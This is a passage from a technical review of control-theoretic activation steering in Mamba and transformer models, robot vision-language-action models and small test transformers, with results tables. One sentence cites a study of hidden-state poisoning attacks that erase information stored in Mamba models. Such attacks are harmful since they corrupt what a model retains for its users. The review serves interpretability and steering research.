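| Amplify selected coordinates in layer 21 | 59.0% | 72.5% |
| Amplify random coordinates in layer 20 | 67.0% | 72.5% |
| Remove layer 20 | 77.0% | 63.5% |
| Remove layer 19 | 33.0% | 63.5% |
| Remove selected coordinates in layer 20 | 78.0% | 63.5% |
| Remove random coordinates in layer 20 | 50.0% | 63.5% |

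The amplification results come from IFEval, where the chosen target did better than the alternatives but only matched the unsteered model. This doesn't fit the reported 17.5 percent gain on the same test. The removal results are also hard to explain. If the coordinates carry useful information that the model underuses, amplifying them should help and deleting them should hurt, but deleting them raised accuracy by 14.5 points. Layer 20 clearly differs from its neighbours, but these experiments don't establish that amplification works by relieving a bottleneck.

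Mohan and colleagues also trained a redesigned model from scratch, and it did better on several long-text tests. The redesign made seven changes at once, including parallel recurrences with different decay rates, so the results don't show that relieving the bottleneck caused the improvement.

### Two findings about the timestep

Mohan and colleagues attribute much of the bottleneck to one set of parameters, the bias in layer 20's timestep formula. Removing this bias changed 45 percent of the model's predictions. This result seems to conflict with Bhattacharya's finding that holding the timestep constant hardly changes which modes carry a layer's output.

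The two experiments changed different parts of the timestep. Mamba computes the timestep by adding a bias to a number that depends on the token, then applying a smooth function that makes the result positive. Bhattacharya replaced the timestep with its average, which removes its variation between tokens but keeps the bias's contribution. The other experiment removed the bias, which shifts the timestep at every token.

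That shift can be large. If the token-dependent part is zero, a bias of −2.25 gives a timestep of 0.1. Removing the bias raises the timestep to 0.69, which shortens the half-life of the slow mode in the two-mode system from 66 tokens to 9.5. A layer could therefore depend heavily on the average timestep even if variation in the timestep has little effect on the ranking of modes.

The experiments also measured different outcomes, with one measuring predictions and the other measuring which modes had the most energy. The findings are compatible, but neither shows that the rescaling works through the timestep. Testing that would require changing layer 20's bias slightly, without rescaling anything, and checking whether the same benchmarks improve.

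The timestep has a fixed bias but still adapts to the input, so Mohan and colleagues go too far when they describe it as fixed after training and unable to adapt.

### Control across layers

Control-theoretic steering is further developed for transformers, but there "time" often means depth in the network. The state is the residual-stream vector at one token, and each layer is one time step. Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026), in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, use a standard method called the linear quadratic regulator. It assumes that small deviations from a reference path follow

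δz_(k+1) = A_k δz_k + u_k

where k is the layer, A_k is the derivative of the layer's output with respect to its input, and u_k is the correction. The regulator minimises a weighted sum of squared deviations and squared corrections. Suppose one layer doubles a deviation of 1, and both squares have equal weight. Making no correction costs 4, because the deviation becomes 2. Cancelling it completely takes a correction of −2 and also costs 4. A correction of −1 leaves a deviation of 1 and costs only 2. With many layers, the regulator works backwards from the last one, so each correction accounts for how later layers will amplify or shrink it.

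Skifstad and colleagues choose a target by averaging the vectors for each of two contrasting sets of prompts, such as toxic and harmless ones, and subtracting one average from the other. The strength of the feature is the vector's component along that difference. At every layer, the controller measures this strength and applies a correction proportional to its gap from the target.

The team computes the derivatives once and reuses them, because computing them for every new prompt would be slow. In Gemma-2-2B, the main directions of these derivatives had a similarity of about 0.8 (on a scale from 0 to 1) across unrelated prompts in early and late layers, but less in middle layers. The team also derived a bound on how far the vector can stray from its reference path. The bound adds up the approximation error from each layer, after accounting for how much the later controlled layers shrink or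 amplify it. It held in ten test runs, but the team estimated its constants from sampled runs, so it doesn't guarantee accuracy on new prompts.

The table compares each model with and without steering. The perplexities come from the toxicity experiment, and the scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, come from the truthfulness experiment.

| Model | Toxic outputs | Perplexity | Truthful and informative | MMLU |
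|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 4.16% → 0.18% | 8.95 → 12.26 | 48.6 → 67.8 | 51.9% → 48.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 5.14% → 0.12% | 6.74 → 8.35 | 46.2 → 63.6 | 64.7% → 65.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 3.26% → 0.12% | 8.30 → 9.01 | 53.2 → 76.3 | 78.8% → 71.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 3.72% → 0.22% | 8.61 → 8.83 | 55.3 → 84.7 | 82.8% → 75.4% |

The improvements are large, but steering for truthfulness lowered the two Qwen models' general knowledge scores by about seven points. A simpler feedback controller with the same targets but no planning through later layers reduced toxicity in the largest model to 0.28 percent. In that case, most of the benefit came from measuring the error at each layer rather than from planning.

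*Steering Robustness into World Action Models via Mechanistic Interpretability and Optimal Control* (Hong, Skifstad and colleagues, 2026) applies the same regulator to robot models that predict future video along with actions. These models remove noise from a prediction in repeated passes, and a separate controller runs across the layers in each pass. The full vectors are too large for this calculation, so the team keeps only a few directions that distinguish normal inputs from disturbed ones, such as images from a shifted camera. In two of three models, a flat boundary in three dimensions separated normal and disturbed inputs well, and steering worked. In the third, LingBot-VA, both the separation and the steering were weak.

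Moving this regulator from layers to tokens in a Mamba model would be difficult because the backward calculation needs every future A_k in advance. This is feasible across layers, because the number of layers and their weights are fixed and the derivatives vary only moderately between prompts. Across tokens, each A_k is a token's decay, which isn't available until the model has written that token. Skifstad and colleagues leave token-by-token generation out of their planning and rerun the controller for each new token. A planner for Mamba would have to estimate the future decays, perhaps from averages, and revise its plan at every token.

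### Observers and controllers for robot behaviour

*Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) borrows the terms observability and controllability for models that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements. It calls a feature, such as how the robot grips an object, observable at a layer if one fixed map recovers it from that layer's vectors for every input. The feature is controllable to a target range if one fixed edit rule brings the robot's behaviour into that range for every input. Kalman's definition of observability requires recovering the whole state, rather than one chosen feature, from outputs combined over time.

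The observer is a linear probe, and the controller makes the smallest edit that brings the probe's reading into range. The formula for that edit comes from Cheng and Amo Alonso's work on steering language models. In practice, neither definition holds exactly, so the team reports success rates. They ran the bottle test in simulation and the other three tests on a real robot.

| Desired behaviour | Unsteered | Prompted | Steered |
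|---|---|---|---|
| Grip a wine bottle at its base | 28% | 40% | 73% |
| Grip a full coffee mug by its handle | 14% | 46% | 74% |
| Choose a banana, not a metal fork, for a blender | 52% | 40% | 100% |
| Choose a glass bowl, not a plastic one, for an oven | 48% | 62% | 100% |

The edits added only about 1 percent to the computing time. By construction, they always bring the probe's reading into range, but this does not guarantee the robot's behaviour, and it still gripped the mug by its rim in 26 percent of trials. Clipping the robot's commanded movements also worked well for limiting how high it lifts an object.

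### When the estimate is wrong

A controller relies on an estimate of the quantity it steers, and in a language model there is usually no true value to check the estimate against. In *Mechanistic Tomography*, Erramilli (2026) built a test where the true value is available, using a small transformer trained on data from two independent hidden Markov models. A hidden Markov model is a random process that moves between unseen states and emits a symbol at each step. One can calculate the exact probability of each hidden state from the symbols emitted so far.

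Steering should change the belief about one process, which Erramilli called the target, without changing the belief about the other, the nuisance. Both beliefs are log-odds. The trained transformer predicted symbols about as well as any model could, and a linear probe recovered the target belief with an R² of about 0.99.

The first experiment compared ten estimates of the target belief while keeping the model, control rule and edit direction the same. Some estimates were accurate, while others were noisy, coarse or based only on the latest symbol. Larger errors in the estimate led to larger errors in control, with a rank correlation of 0.95.

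The linear probe sometimes gave slightly better control than the exact belief, even though it estimated the true belief less accurately. Erramilli explains that the controller edits the transformer's own representation, which the probe can match more closely. An observer for steering therefore needs to track what the model represents, even where that representation is wrong.

The second experiment deliberately mixed the target and nuisance beliefs. The controller used the target plus half the nuisance as its estimate and edited the model along a similar mixture of their directions.

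| Control | Mean squared error of the target |
|---|---|
| None | 25.02 |
| Mixed estimate and direction | 4.81 |
| Exact target belief, target direction only | 3.56 |

The mixed controller removed 81 percent of the target error, compared with 86 percent for the exact one. But movement of the nuisance belief, which the controller should have left alone, rose from 0.037 to 0.079. Hitting the target therefore doesn't show that an edit used the intended direction. The experiment changed both the estimate and the direction, so the results don't establish which one caused the extra movement.

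Predictions based on small edits can also be less accurate for large ones. In the same transformer, Erramilli used gradients to predict the effects of edits of two sizes. For the larger size, the predictions explained 82 percent of the variation, because the model's response levelled off. Multiplying every prediction by the same fitted constant raised this to 96 percent. A recurrence responds linearly to state edits of any size, but the gates and layers above it do not, so predictions for a recurrent model also need testing at the intended edit size.

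No single constant can correct for two edits that interact. Erramilli tested this in GPT-2 on sentences such as "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Alice gave a book to", which should end with "Bob". Removing the parts that write the correct name lowered its lead over the other name by 0.30, measured in log-odds. Removing the parts that suppress repeated names raised the lead by 2.27. Removing both raised it by 0.14, not the 1.97 expected if the effects added, because with the correct name no longer written, there was little left to suppress. Interactions do not always matter, however. In a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, an additive prediction explained 98 percent of the variation in a measure of refusal.

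### Feedback on a recurrent state

Later input can undo a single edit to a recurrent state. *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models* (2026) reports that some inputs can erase information that a Mamba-based model has stored. A feedback controller could restore a lost edit by reading the state after every token and correcting it.

A search found no work that uses feedback to control the recurrent state of a large selective model. Existing edits to the state are fixed in advance, and existing feedback methods act on the layers of other kinds of networks.

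The simplest such controller would apply the smallest edit after every token. In the two-mode system with decays of 0.9 and 0.5, suppose the state is (2, 1), no further input arrives, and the controller has to keep the sum of the coordinates at 3. After one token, the state decays to (1.8, 0.5), so the controller adds 0.35 to each coordinate. The corrections gradually shrink to 0.25 per coordinate, and the state settles at (2.5, 0.5).

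The sum is 3 after every correction, but the difference between the coordinates rises from 1 to 2. If that difference stored the language of the text, the controller would change the language signal even while keeping the sum exactly on target. The smallest edit doesn't account for the different decay rates, so the slow mode retains more of each correction. The controller can prevent this by restoring both coordinates to (2, 1) with an edit of (0.2, 0.5) after every token, but it would also need a rule for how the difference should change as the text continues.
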